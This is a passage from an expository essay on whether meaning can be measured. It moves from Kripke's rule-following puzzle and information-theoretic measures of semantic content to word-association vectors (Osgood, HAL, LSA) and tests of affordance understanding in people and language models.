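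The philosopher David Lewis showed how even a new signal could get its meaning from use. Suppose a lookout can hang up one lantern or two to tell a rider whether the enemy is coming by land or by sea. At first, one lantern could stand for either. If the two men happen to match each signal to the right response and keep doing so, they have a convention, and the signals have acquired a meaning. But Lewis's senders and receivers already have beliefs and goals, so his account explains how signals could get their meaning from use more easily than it explains how thoughts get theirs.

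### Plus and "quus"

If use settles meaning, how much use is enough? Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, illustrate the problem with the series 2, 4, 8. Someone who doubles each number will continue with 16. Someone who adds 2 and 4 in turn will continue with 10. The formula

f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 7004. More terms would eliminate these rivals, but there would always be others.

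Saul Kripke made the problem much more personal in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. For example, 20 + 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic accepts your arithmetic but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

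You might say that you were following a rule to count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, and count the whole heap. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can question any rule for applying a rule in the same way. This is the difficulty for Goodenough's project, because a written list of rules doesn't settle how to apply them.

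Another reply is that you were disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A child who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If dispositions settled what she meant, she would be correctly calculating something other than addition. Dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

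Kripke argues that simplicity helps us choose between the hypotheses that someone means plus and that they mean quus, but doesn't explain what would make either of them true. Plus is simpler than quus, which is a good reason to guess that someone means plus, just as 16 is a better guess than 7004. Researchers who want to know what a person or a machine is computing constantly have to make guesses of this kind.

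Kripke reads Wittgenstein as arguing that nothing in your mind or your past makes it a fact that you meant addition by "plus". Wittgenstein's solution, on this reading, is to look at the community. Other people say you mean addition when your answers agree with theirs, and they correct you when your answers don't. Someone who examined you in isolation would therefore miss the agreement that other people rely on. Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein held this view.

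An obvious weakness of this solution is that the community has also done only a finite number of sums. The sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any human has ever added, and ask whether all of us have meant quus. Kripke can answer that he was describing when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, not offering a new fact in place of the missing one. But then it is unclear why a shared practice should settle what "plus" means better than an individual's habits do, except that other people can notice mistakes.

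### Learning the practice

Children learn that a lifted hat is a greeting from a limited number of greetings, and they learn to add from a limited number of sums. Baggio holds that all aspects of word meaning, including those that depend on facts outside the mind, are ultimately learned and represented in the brain. If a child can become familiar with a practice from finite evidence, a machine that learns from examples might too. Kripke's sceptic cannot rule this out for machines without also ruling it out for children.

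A program that merely continues a pattern is weak evidence for this. Ghojogh and Ghojogh built one that generates the next dataset in a series by extending the trend in the earlier datasets' statistics while keeping the result similar to them. But they chose the scoring formula that determines which continuation is best, and nobody with a practice of their own corrects the program when it goes wrong.

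How much this matters depends on what familiarity involves. Panofsky's viewer can learn the subject of the *Last Supper* from a book, so a system with enough books and pictures might learn to recognise it too. Taylor requires more than this, because he says we can understand the emotions of another civilisation only by somehow getting into its way of life, even if just in imagination. For example, we can't explain shame without mentioning shameful situations and the wish to hide, and we can't explain that kind of hiding without mentioning shame. Whether a language model takes part in any way of life is a separate question, but it may not need to do so to tell a man greeting someone from a man cooling his head.

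The need for familiarity also doesn't prevent people from measuring reliably. Suppose that two people who grew up with winking watch 100 film clips and sort them into winks and twitches. They both call 40 of the clips winks and 45 twitches, and they disagree about the other 15, so they agree 85% of the time. The first judge has called 50 clips winks and the second 45. If they had guessed independently at those rates, they would still have agreed on about half of the clips:

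0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50

A common statistic, kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which is respectable.

The 0.70 describes the judges, not the winks, because both judges could have mistaken the same parody for a real wink. To find out, someone would have to ask the boys or watch what happened next. But laboratories face similar limits when they identify blood groups, and their technicians also need training. Panofsky likewise thinks that an expert in painting who says "Rembrandt around 1650" is in the same position as a doctor who says "cancer", because later investigation can show either of them wrong.

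## Measuring meaning as information

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication measures the information in a message without requiring anyone to understand it. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. In David Lewis's story of the lanterns, one lantern means the enemy is coming by land and two mean by sea. If the two routes are equally likely, each signal carries −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If an attack by sea has a probability of only 1/8, the signal for it carries 3 bits. These numbers don't specify what either signal means, so the rider could know them all and still not know whether to look out for ships.

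*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) quotes Shannon's remark that the semantic aspects of communication "are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer designing a telegraph line needs to know how often each message will occur, so that common messages can have short codes, but doesn't need to know what the messages mean. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver points out that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. He adds that the engineering could still turn out to be relevant to meaning.

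Carnap and Bar-Hillel complained that people were drawing conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, even though the theory doesn't cover it. They proposed a separate theory for the information in declarative sentences.

### Counting what a sentence rules out

Their theory starts from the idea that a sentence is informative because it rules out possibilities. One of their examples is a census of a village with three inhabitants. Suppose the census records only whether each person is young or old. The village then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Let p, q and r be the sentences that the first, second and third inhabitants are young. The sentence p rules out the four states in which the first inhabitant is old.

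The logical probability of a sentence s, written m(s), is the total probability of the states in which it is true. If all eight states are equally likely, m(p) is 4/8. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures of how much a sentence conveys:

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

| Sentence | States in which it is true | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or not p | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| p or q | 6 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
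| p | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| q | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| p and q | 2 | 3/4 | 2 |
| p and q and r | 1 | 7/8 | 3 |
| p and not p | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted two measures because their intuitions conflicted. The three facts are independent, so each should add the same amount of information. On inf each does, and the total goes from 1 to 2 to 3. On cont, the second fact adds only 1/4 and the third only 1/8, because p and q both rule out the states in which the first two inhabitants are old, and cont counts those states once. Counting them once also seems reasonable, so they concluded that people have at least two different ideas of the amount of information in a sentence.

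Bits add up like the lengths of rods laid end to end, which was Michell's model of a quantity, only when the sentences are independent. In another of their examples, an object can be any of 64 kinds. Two sentences each narrow this down to a different set of 32 kinds, so each carries 1 bit. If the two sets have only one kind in common, the sentences together carry 6 bits rather than 2. The sum comes out right if we say that the second sentence carries 5 bits for someone who already knows the first, but then the amount depends on what the listener knows.

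The amount of information also depends on how likely each state is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel note that if all states are equally likely, nobody can learn from experience. Finding that two inhabitants are young leaves the probability that the third is young at 1/2. For ordinary science they prefer measures on which finding one young inhabitant makes the next more likely to be young. One such measure assigns equal probability to there being zero, one, two or three young inhabitants. The sentence that all three are young then has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits instead of 3, although its meaning is unchanged.

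The sentences p and q each carry 1 bit, but they are about different people. Carnap and Bar-Hillel distinguish information from the amount of information, so this would not have troubled them. The information in a sentence is, roughly, the list of states it rules out. The lists for p and q have the same length but different entries. The list is closer to a meaning than either number is, but it is not a quantity.

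The list of possibilities a sentence rules out is still not very close to its meaning. "17 × 19 = 323" and every other truth of logic or arithmetic rule out nothing, so they all have the same empty list even though they mean different things. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defend this by imagining an ideal listener who already knows all of logic and mathematics. Someone must also know what a sentence is about before they can list what it rules out, so an archaeologist couldn't use the theory to find out what an undeciphered tablet says.

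### Too informative to be true

The sentence "p and not p" rules out all eight states, so it gets the highest possible score on both measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and said that a contradiction asserts too much and is "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the result a paradox. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, he observes that it means "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon".

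Floridi thinks the mistake was to ignore truth. He holds that false information is no more information than a false policeman is a policeman. His measure starts with a sentence's discrepancy from the actual situation, θ, which is 0 for a sentence that is true and completely precise. It rises towards 1 as a true sentence becomes vaguer, and falls towards −1 as a false sentence becomes less accurate. The informativeness of the sentence is

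ι = 1 − θ²

A contradiction has θ = −1 and a tautology such as "p or not p" has θ = 1, so both score 0 and the paradox disappears.

Suppose all three villagers are young. For a vague truth, θ is the share of possible states that fit it. "At least one villager is young" fits 7 states out of 8, so its informativeness is 1 − (7/8)² = 0.23. For a false but complete description, θ is minus the share of its claims that are wrong. A description that gets one of the three ages wrong scores 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. Someone who wants to know the villagers' ages might well prefer the second description, and Floridi allows that a slightly inaccurate description can be more useful than a vague truth. But it is odd that a false description scores so well in a theory that does not count false information as information.

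Scoring the sentences this way requires knowing the villagers' real ages. The scores also change as the villagers age, while the sentences keep their meanings. So this method measures accuracy and precision, which depend on the world as well as on what a sentence means. Floridi was trying to build a quantitative theory, but he says that the closer a standard of equal information comes to sameness of meaning, the harder it is to quantify and the more it depends on an intelligent receiver who understands the context. This is close to what Panofsky and Geertz believed.

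### A forecast of rain

A monkey's alarm call has no dictionary definition, so a theory of such signals cannot start from a list of what they rule out. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a signal has the content that the world is in a certain state if the signal makes that state certain when it would not otherwise have been. Very few signals are that reliable. His condition also implies that a signal's content can never be false. If an alarm call can occur when there is no snake, it does not make the presence of a snake certain, so its content cannot be "there is a snake".

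Brian Skyrms dropped the requirement of certainty in his book *Signals* (2010). For Skyrms, as Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains, the content of a signal is a vector, or list, of the changes that it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. The entry for each state is

log₂( P(state given the signal) / P(state) )

Suppose that it rains on one day in four, and that on days when the forecast is for rain, it rains nine times out of ten. The forecast raises the probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of dry weather from 0.75 to 0.1. The entries are

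rain: log₂(0.9 / 0.25) = +1.85

dry: log₂(0.1 / 0.75) = −2.91

To get the amount of information in the forecast, Skyrms averages the entries, weighting each by the probability of its state after the signal:

0.9 × 1.85 + 0.1 × (−2.91) = 1.37 bits

In a wetter town, where only one day in four is dry, a forecast that raises the probability of dry weather from 0.25 to 0.9 also carries 1.37 bits. Someone who knew only the averages couldn't tell which town called for an umbrella. But the vector for the second forecast is −2.91 for rain and +1.85 for dry, which shows both which weather the forecast favours and by how much.

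Isaac (2018) claims that a vector of this kind represents all of a signal's information content. Godfrey-Smith doubts that changes in probability are what a listener needs. A signal that raised the probability of rain from 0.01 to 0.036 would also have an entry of +1.85 for rain, since 0.036 is 3.6 times 0.01, but almost nobody would take an umbrella. He suggests listing the probabilities after the signal instead, which in the earlier example are 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry. One problem with this is that a forecast of a 25% chance of rain would have a definite content even if it left the probabilities unchanged. He replies that this does no harm as long as other forecasts would have given a different figure.

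He doesn't think we have to choose. A signal has many relations to the world, and asking for *the* content suggests that a meaning is either in a sign or not in it. Like Reddy, Godfrey-Smith thinks this containment metaphor is probably a bad one. The calculation supports them, because nobody could work out either list from the sound of the forecaster's voice. Both lists depend on how often it rains and how often the forecaster is right. On this point, people who measure information agree with those who say that meaning cannot be extracted from the vehicle alone.

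Using these numbers also requires some interpretation by the researcher. A forecast of rain raises the probability of wet pavements, low air pressure and good umbrella sales. If a researcher had listed the states as "wet pavement" and "dry pavement", the entries could have been almost the same as for states of the weather. The forecast is about the weather, not pavements, but its effect on the probabilities doesn't establish that.

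### Getting it wrong

A day is sometimes dry even though the forecast gave rain a probability of 0.9. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring a signal's distance from the truth as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual state. The forecast is then −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits from the truth on a rainy day and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits away on a dry one. This is a sensible way to score a forecaster, but it does not make the forecast false, as a lie has to be. The forecast gave dry weather a probability of 0.1, so on this view its content did not rule out a dry day.

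Skyrms defines misinformation too broadly. In his definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that is not actual. If your keys are in the kitchen and someone truthfully tells you that they are in the kitchen or the hall, the probability that they are in the hall goes up, so the statement counts as misinformation under this definition. Godfrey-Smith objects that a speaker who holds back part of the truth has not deceived anybody.

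Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) developed an alternative in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. They discuss vervet monkeys, which make a particular call when they see a snake, prompting other monkeys to run for cover. If nine out of ten calls are false alarms, a snake is still improbable after a call, but the monkeys keep calling and running because of the occasions when there is one. They call the state that keeps the behaviour going, here the presence of a snake, the signal's functional content. A signal has functional content only if evolution, learning or some other process of selection holds the behaviour at an equilibrium, where neither the sender nor the receiver could do better by changing alone.

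The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the receiver's best single action in the absence of signals, and work out what sender and receiver would each gain from it on average. These are their baselines.
2. For each state in which the signal occurs, check whether both of them do better than their baselines. If they do, take the smaller of the two improvements. If not, the state gets 0.
3. Multiply the improvement by the probability of that state given the signal.
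4. Divide each result by the total, so that the list adds up to 1.

Suppose that a snake is present on 10% of calls and wild dogs on 5%, and that the call brings a benefit of 8 units when there is a snake, 4 when there are dogs and none otherwise. Multiplying frequency by benefit gives 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for snakes and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for dogs, so the functional content is 0.8 snake and 0.2 dogs. These numbers are each animal's share of the benefit that keeps the call in use. They are not probabilities, since most calls are made when neither animal is present.

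The method can identify a lie. In one of the paper's models, males can display to females, which lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Mating gives any male a payoff of 2, and it gives the female 2 if the male is high-quality and 0 if he is low-quality. If she refuses, both get 1. At the equilibrium, all high-quality males and some low-quality males display, half of the displaying males are low-quality, and females accept half of the males who display. Without signals, females would do best to refuse every male, so their baseline payoff is 1.

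A high-quality male who displays gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 = 1.25 on average, and the female gets 1.5, both above the baseline. A low-quality male gets exactly 1, and the female gets 0.5. So the functional content of the display is "high quality", although the probabilities after the signal are both 0.5. When a low-quality male displays, his signal is false, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her.

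This is a real improvement, but the baseline can have strange effects. Another of the models has three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender has to use one signal for both state 1 and state 2. Both parties gain 7 from the receiver's response in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and their baseline is 4. The payoff in state 2 does not exceed the baseline, so the functional content is "state 1" alone. The signal therefore seems to be false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, although the two parties have the same interests and no better signal is available. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would become "state 1 or state 2" and the signal would be true. Shea and colleagues do not count this as a case of false content, but it is hard to see how their definition avoids that result.

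They also admit that in one model the sender and receiver have no functional content in common, because a signal benefits the sender only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. They don't claim to have captured the meaning of human language, but suggest that the properties they describe may be simpler relatives or precursors of it. Skyrms and Barrett (2018), in *Propositional Content in Signals*, likewise describe propositional content, the kind that can be true or false, as emerging when signalling settles into a pattern. On either account, a signal nobody has used before would have no such content, which is the difficulty that new words pose for the view that meaning is use.

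### What a bird needs to know

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep itself in existence. The paper uses a contrast between rocks and birds to define it. If we moved rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster than before. But some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If we moved a large number of these birds, each to a different forest, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die over the following year.

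They start with mutual information, which measures how much the state of the environment, y, tells us about the state of the system, x:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between a system and its environment is 0 if the two are independent. The researcher chooses a viability function, which measures how well the system is maintaining itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy, because a living body stays within a narrower range of states than a dead one. The researcher then runs a model of the system and its environment twice, once as they are and once with the correlation between them scrambled. The difference in viability at the end is the value of the information.

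To measure semantic information, the researcher scrambles only part of the match between the system and its environment, by blurring certain differences in the environment so that the system cannot respond to them. The researcher tries to destroy as much mutual information as possible without changing the system's viability. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places has food, which is 1 bit, and has another 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. A researcher could scramble everything except the bit about food without changing the animal's viability, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert would count only 1 of the 1,001 bits as meaningful.

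The amount of information and its value can differ greatly. If the food is a hamburger with a million joules and the animal has time to try only one of the two places, it loses half a million joules on average by not knowing where to go. With a smaller meal, the animal would still have 1 bit but would lose less without it. The value would be negative for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

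Researchers can carry out this procedure on simple models. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulated forager that finds food with a sensor. Adding noise to the sensor reduced the information that reached the forager, but up to a point this did not affect its survival. Beyond that point, according to *The Physics of Life* (2025), survival fell steadily as the noise increased.

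Kolchinsky and Wolpert want information to be meaningful to the system itself. They criticise theories that assign the system a goal, such as making money on the stock market, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist who chose the goal. *The Physics of Life* presents the viability function as avoiding this problem because it comes from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves say that the scientist chooses the function. They defend the choice by arguing that a system must survive to achieve almost any other goal, and they hope that someone will find an objective way to derive the function.

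The scientist also chooses the period of time. Remembering where the food is may not affect whether a bird survives the next minute, but it may determine whether the bird survives a winter. The same memory would then contain no semantic information over the minute but a good deal over the winter. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a period between a tenth of a second and a hundred years.

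The method identifies the content of meaning as well as measuring its amount. After the harmless scrambling, each state of the bird's brain still goes with certain probabilities for where the food is, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the state's semantic content. The method may give more than one answer. Suppose a bird remembers two stores of food and needs only one of them to survive. A researcher could harmlessly scramble its memory of either store, but not of both. The method would then give two equally good accounts of what the bird's memory is about, although the bird remembers both places.

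A bigger problem is that most of what people understand has little to do with staying alive. Knowing that Hamlet was mad is unlikely to prolong anyone's life, so the measure would normally count that information as meaningless. "Meaningful" can describe what matters to someone or what stands for something, and this measure is of what matters. A sign that reads "water" could save a traveller in the desert and be useless to someone standing beside a tap, but both would understand it the same way.

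## Measuring meaning by counting associations

According to the familiarity claim, people grasp a word by knowing the associations and practices around it. Some psychologists and computer scientists accept that meaning lies in associations but argue that these can be counted.

One way to count a word's associations is to say the word to many people and record the first word that comes to each person's mind. The American psychologist Charles Osgood objected in *The Nature and Measurement of Meaning* (1952) that the frequencies of such responses do not reveal what a word means. For example, many people respond to "black" with "white", but "black" does not mean white. Others respond to "bread" with "butter" because they eat the two together. The counts show which words bring others to mind, but they do not distinguish synonyms from opposites or from words for things that go together.

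### Osgood's rating scales

Osgood instead asked people to rate words on a series of seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad or fast and slow. He called this method the semantic differential. Ratings on many of the scales rise and fall together. For instance, a word that people rate as good is usually also rated as pleasant. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such groups of scales and replaces each group with one underlying dimension, or factor. Osgood and his colleagues found three main factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for the most variation in the ratings.

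Suppose that people's average ratings for "nurse", on scales from −3 to +3, are +2 for evaluation, +1 for potency and +1 for activity. This profile records roughly how people feel about nurses, but it leaves out that nurses are people who look after the sick. "Vaccine" could easily get the same three ratings. Osgood measured the difference between two words by the straight-line distance between their profiles, which would be zero here. That result is acceptable for his purpose, because he regarded the ratings as a measure of a word's emotional colouring.

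Even when we use the distance only to measure feeling, we assume that the step from +1 to +2 is as large as the step from +2 to +3. Michell would want evidence for that. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give "hunting" +3 for evaluation and the other half give it −3, its average is 0, the same as for a word that leaves everyone indifferent.

### From neighbours to numbers

Counting words in texts avoids having to ask anybody for ratings. HAL (Hyperspace Analogue to Language), which Curt Burgess and Kevin Lund developed in the 1990s, does this with a window of ten words that moves through a text of about 300 million words. As Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, describe it, two adjacent words get a value of 10, two words with one other word between them get 9, and so on down to 1. In the sentence "Erik used his shirt to dry his feet", the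 word "shirt" gets these values:

| | Erik | used | his | to | dry | feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "shirt" | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After "shirt" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

HAL adds up such values over the whole text. If the vocabulary has 70,000 words, "shirt" has 70,000 totals for the words before it and 70,000 for the words after it. These 140,000 numbers are its vector, and HAL treats them as its meaning. "Street" and "road" get similar vectors because they have similar neighbours, even if they rarely appear in the same sentence. When Burgess and Lund mapped some of the vectors, the words fell roughly into groups such as animals and body parts, although "finger" and "leg" were closer to "cat" and "mouse" than to "hand" or "foot".

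In one version, latent semantic analysis (LSA), by Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, starts from a table of how often each of about 60,000 words occurs in each of 30,473 encyclopedia articles. Singular value decomposition then reduces the table to about 300 dimensions that preserve its main patterns. As a result, two words can get similar vectors without ever occurring in the same article. LSA scored about as well on an English synonym test as non-native speakers applying to American colleges. Landauer and Dumais suggested that people may learn most of what words refer to from experience with words alone.

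The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Suppose a tiny text has only two words worth counting, "wear" and "dry", and the totals are (4, 3) for "shirt", (5, 0) for "glasses" and (0, 5) for "towel". The cosine for "shirt" and "glasses" is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8, and for "shirt" and "towel" it is 0.6. Doubling both totals for "shirt" would leave these results unchanged, so a common word can be compared fairly with a rare one. By this measure, a shirt is more like a pair of glasses than like a towel, which is reasonable for getting dressed but not for drying one's feet.

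### A newspaper and a matchbook

Glenberg and Robertson built an experiment around cases like this to study affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object lets someone with a particular body do. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. In one of their 18 scenarios, Mike is walking into a freezing wind, and a scarf is too expensive for him. He goes into a shop and buys something else to cover his face. In the afforded version he buys a newspaper, which would work. In the nonafforded version he buys a matchbook, which would not. In the related version he buys a ski-mask, which would work and which people also associate with faces.

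Twenty-four students rated how sensible each sentence was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The ratings below come from the students who made this rating before any other.

| Version | Mike's purchase | Average LSA cosine between sentence and setting | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded | Newspaper | 0.42 | 4.32 |
| Nonafforded | Matchbook | 0.43 | 1.31 |
| Related | Ski-mask | 0.43 | 6.10 |

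Glenberg and Robertson's experiment shows that two sentences can be almost equally close to their setting by LSA's measure when only one of them makes sense to people. This refutes the claim that the cosine captures how well a sentence fits its context. The experiment doesn't estimate how often LSA fails, because they deliberately wrote the afforded and nonafforded sentences to have nearly equal cosines.

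LSA missed the difference because it represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors, and changing one or two words hardly moves the average. Comparing just the important words didn't help. The cosine of "face" was 0.06 with "newspaper" and 0.03 with "matchbook", but 0.46 with "ski-mask". Writers seldom mention newspapers or matchbooks in the same contexts as faces. The students could work out that a newspaper is big enough to cover a face even if they had never seen anyone use one that way.

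A second experiment used the same objects in both roles, which ruled out the possibility that the matchbooks were just less useful than the newspapers. In its sentences, Kate either gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a tile or reaches up with a broom to remove gum from one, and the tile is on either the floor or the ceiling. Students who judged sensibility first gave an average rating of 5.34 to the afforded sentences, in which the action suits the tile's position, and 2.25 to the nonafforded ones, although the average cosines were 0.31 and 0.30.

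In a third experiment, students read a story in which Lori's new table had one short leg and she had noticed a pile of books in the corner. The story ended, "She booked the leg." Most people have never seen "book" used like this, but the students gave the intended paraphrase for sentences of this kind 96% of the time. When the same sentences followed stories in which the action made no sense, students gave that paraphrase only 13% of the time. The cosines for the two kinds of story were almost the same.

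Glenberg and Robertson also give an example about classical conditioning. LSA gave "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli" a cosine of 0.36 with the preceding sentence, and gave "The procedure is based on pairing two types of Pavlov" a cosine of 0.38.

They concluded, much more broadly, that no system whose symbols are connected only to other symbols could ever distinguish the newspaper from the matchbook. One of their arguments was that such a system would reason too freely. Matchbooks are made of cardboard, people can recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face, so the system would conclude that a matchbook can too. They considered ranking such conclusions by probability, but objected that even unlikely combinations can make sense. For example, half a pencil pushed through a tennis ball makes a usable spinner for a board game. This shows that ranking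 is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

### Vehicles without names

If associations alone are enough for meaning, a person who learned them without being told the subject should be able to work it out. Glenberg and Mehta (2008) tested this in *Constraint on covariation*. They checked 102 two-wheeled vehicles around a university campus for 29 features, such as being noisy or having a mirror. Students then spent about half an hour learning which features went together, seeing them only as unlabelled buttons that lit up on a screen.

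The students then chose what they had been studying from six options, which included furniture, mammals and celestial objects. Only 5% chose two-wheeled vehicles, compared with 12% of a control group who had studied nothing. Glenberg and Mehta then revealed most of the names and asked about the remaining buttons and kinds of vehicle. They counted an answer as right if it fell in the correct category, human-powered or motorised. For the kinds of vehicle, the learners were right 50% of the time and the control group 47%. In a second experiment, about half of the features had labels throughout, but the learners still did no better than the control group.

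The learners may have known less than their test results suggest. Before the final questions, they had to correctly answer at least 9 of 12 yes-or-no questions about which features went together. A guesser has a 7.3% chance of passing on one attempt, but learners in the first experiment needed eight attempts on average, and a guesser has about a 45% chance of passing at least once in eight. Glenberg and Mehta also used only one topic and told the students to look for patterns, whereas most people learn the patterns of their language without trying. The experiments are better evidence about what people can do in half an hour than about what a large body of text contains.

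Glenberg and Mehta also argue that researchers have reversed cause and effect. In their view, "cow" and "bovine" appear in similar texts because they have similar meanings, not the other way round. This seems right for many words, but it would not by itself prevent the counts from measuring meaning. A mercury thermometer can measure temperature because warmer air makes the mercury rise.

### Language models on the same sentences

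Twenty-two years after the first experiments, *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested three language models on the 18 original scenarios. It mainly used surprisal, which is Shannon's measure of information applied to the probability a model gives a word in its context. If a model is sensitive to affordances, "matchbook" should have a higher surprisal than "newspaper" in the story about Mike.

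BERT and RoBERTa, the two smaller models, showed no reliable difference in surprisal between afforded and nonafforded objects. GPT-3, which had learned from far more text, gave the nonafforded objects a higher surprisal on average. GPT-3 had learned only from text, so this result counts heavily against Glenberg and Robertson's claim that no system of this kind could tell the two apart.

GPT-3 did not match people, however. Jones and colleagues collected new ratings from 123 students and found that GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation, while whether a sentence was afforded or nonafforded explained 34% on its own. They concluded that people use processes that go beyond the statistics of language. But one model's shortfall can't establish that, because a later model trained on text might do better.

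Later models did better. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) compared models with people on tasks that involved choosing a suitable object. When prompted to write out its reasoning first, GPT-4o performed as well as people, while the older GPT-3.5 was far behind. Adding objects to choose from made the task harder for both people and models.

Questions about images gave a very different result. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that accept both pictures and text, partly on affordances that are misleading, change over time or depend on culture. Gemini-2.0-Pro, one of the best models, got 18% of the answers exactly right, whereas people got 81% to 85%.

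Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what systems can do in late 2026. The original sentences are also a poor test now, because they have been public for a quarter of a century and a new model may have learned from text that discusses them. New examples are safer tests, and The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* describes one that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023. It answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off.

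It is less clear what a success would show about counting. HAL and LSA give "glasses" the same vector in every sentence, while a language model computes a new one each time from the surrounding words. Glenberg and Robertson point out that Erik could dry his feet with his glasses if they were a huge joke pair made of sponge. A language model's vector for "glasses" can at least reflect that they are made of sponge. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that models learn affordances mostly because people write about what objects are for. It leaves open whether a chair is meaningful to a model that has learned the chair's affordances.

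### What similarity scores record

LSA's success with synonyms suggests that cosines can rank words by something like similarity of meaning, even if no vector is a meaning. But Osgood's complaint applies here too, because "black" and "white" occur in similar contexts and so can have a high cosine despite being opposites. *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2018) observes that embeddings cannot explain which aspects of "coffee" and "tea" make them similar. Which aspects matter may depend on whether someone wants to stay awake or wants a drink that contains milk.

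Two words may not have a single similarity to measure. Glenberg and Mehta use Robert French's example of a credit card, which is like a hotel key in shape, like a ruler when used to draw a straight line, and like a breeze when used as a fan. A fixed score for "credit card" and "ruler" cannot be right for every purpose. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating the purpose first, as people do when they compare two cars for fuel consumption.

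Even for a single purpose, the scores give only an ordinal scale. Cosines of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 are equally spaced, but the corresponding angles of 0°, 37° and 53° are not, and the texts don't determine which spacing is right.

The scores also depend on whose words the researchers counted. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition*, note that people often mention the beach and summer together because they often go to the beach in summer. In Australian texts "Christmas" might have "beach" among its neighbours, while in Norwegian texts it would more often have "snow", and neither set of counts would be wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that writers also leave out what everyone can see. The counts are therefore an incomplete record even of the writers' own associations. If neuroscientists train a decoder to predict these vectors from a brain scan,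 its output will reflect the same texts regardless of who is scanned.

A Norwegian who has never spent Christmas on a beach could learn from the Australian counts that people there associate the two. This is some of the knowledge that, according to the familiarity claim, only insiders can have. But she already knows what a beach is, and the counts would be much less useful to someone who knew none of the words.

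## Recovering meaning from structure alone

The main rival to the no-extraction claim is that the relations among a system's parts, if rich enough, determine what each part means. An outsider who knew none of the meanings but had all the relations could then work out the meanings from those relations alone, given enough time.

### A record in space

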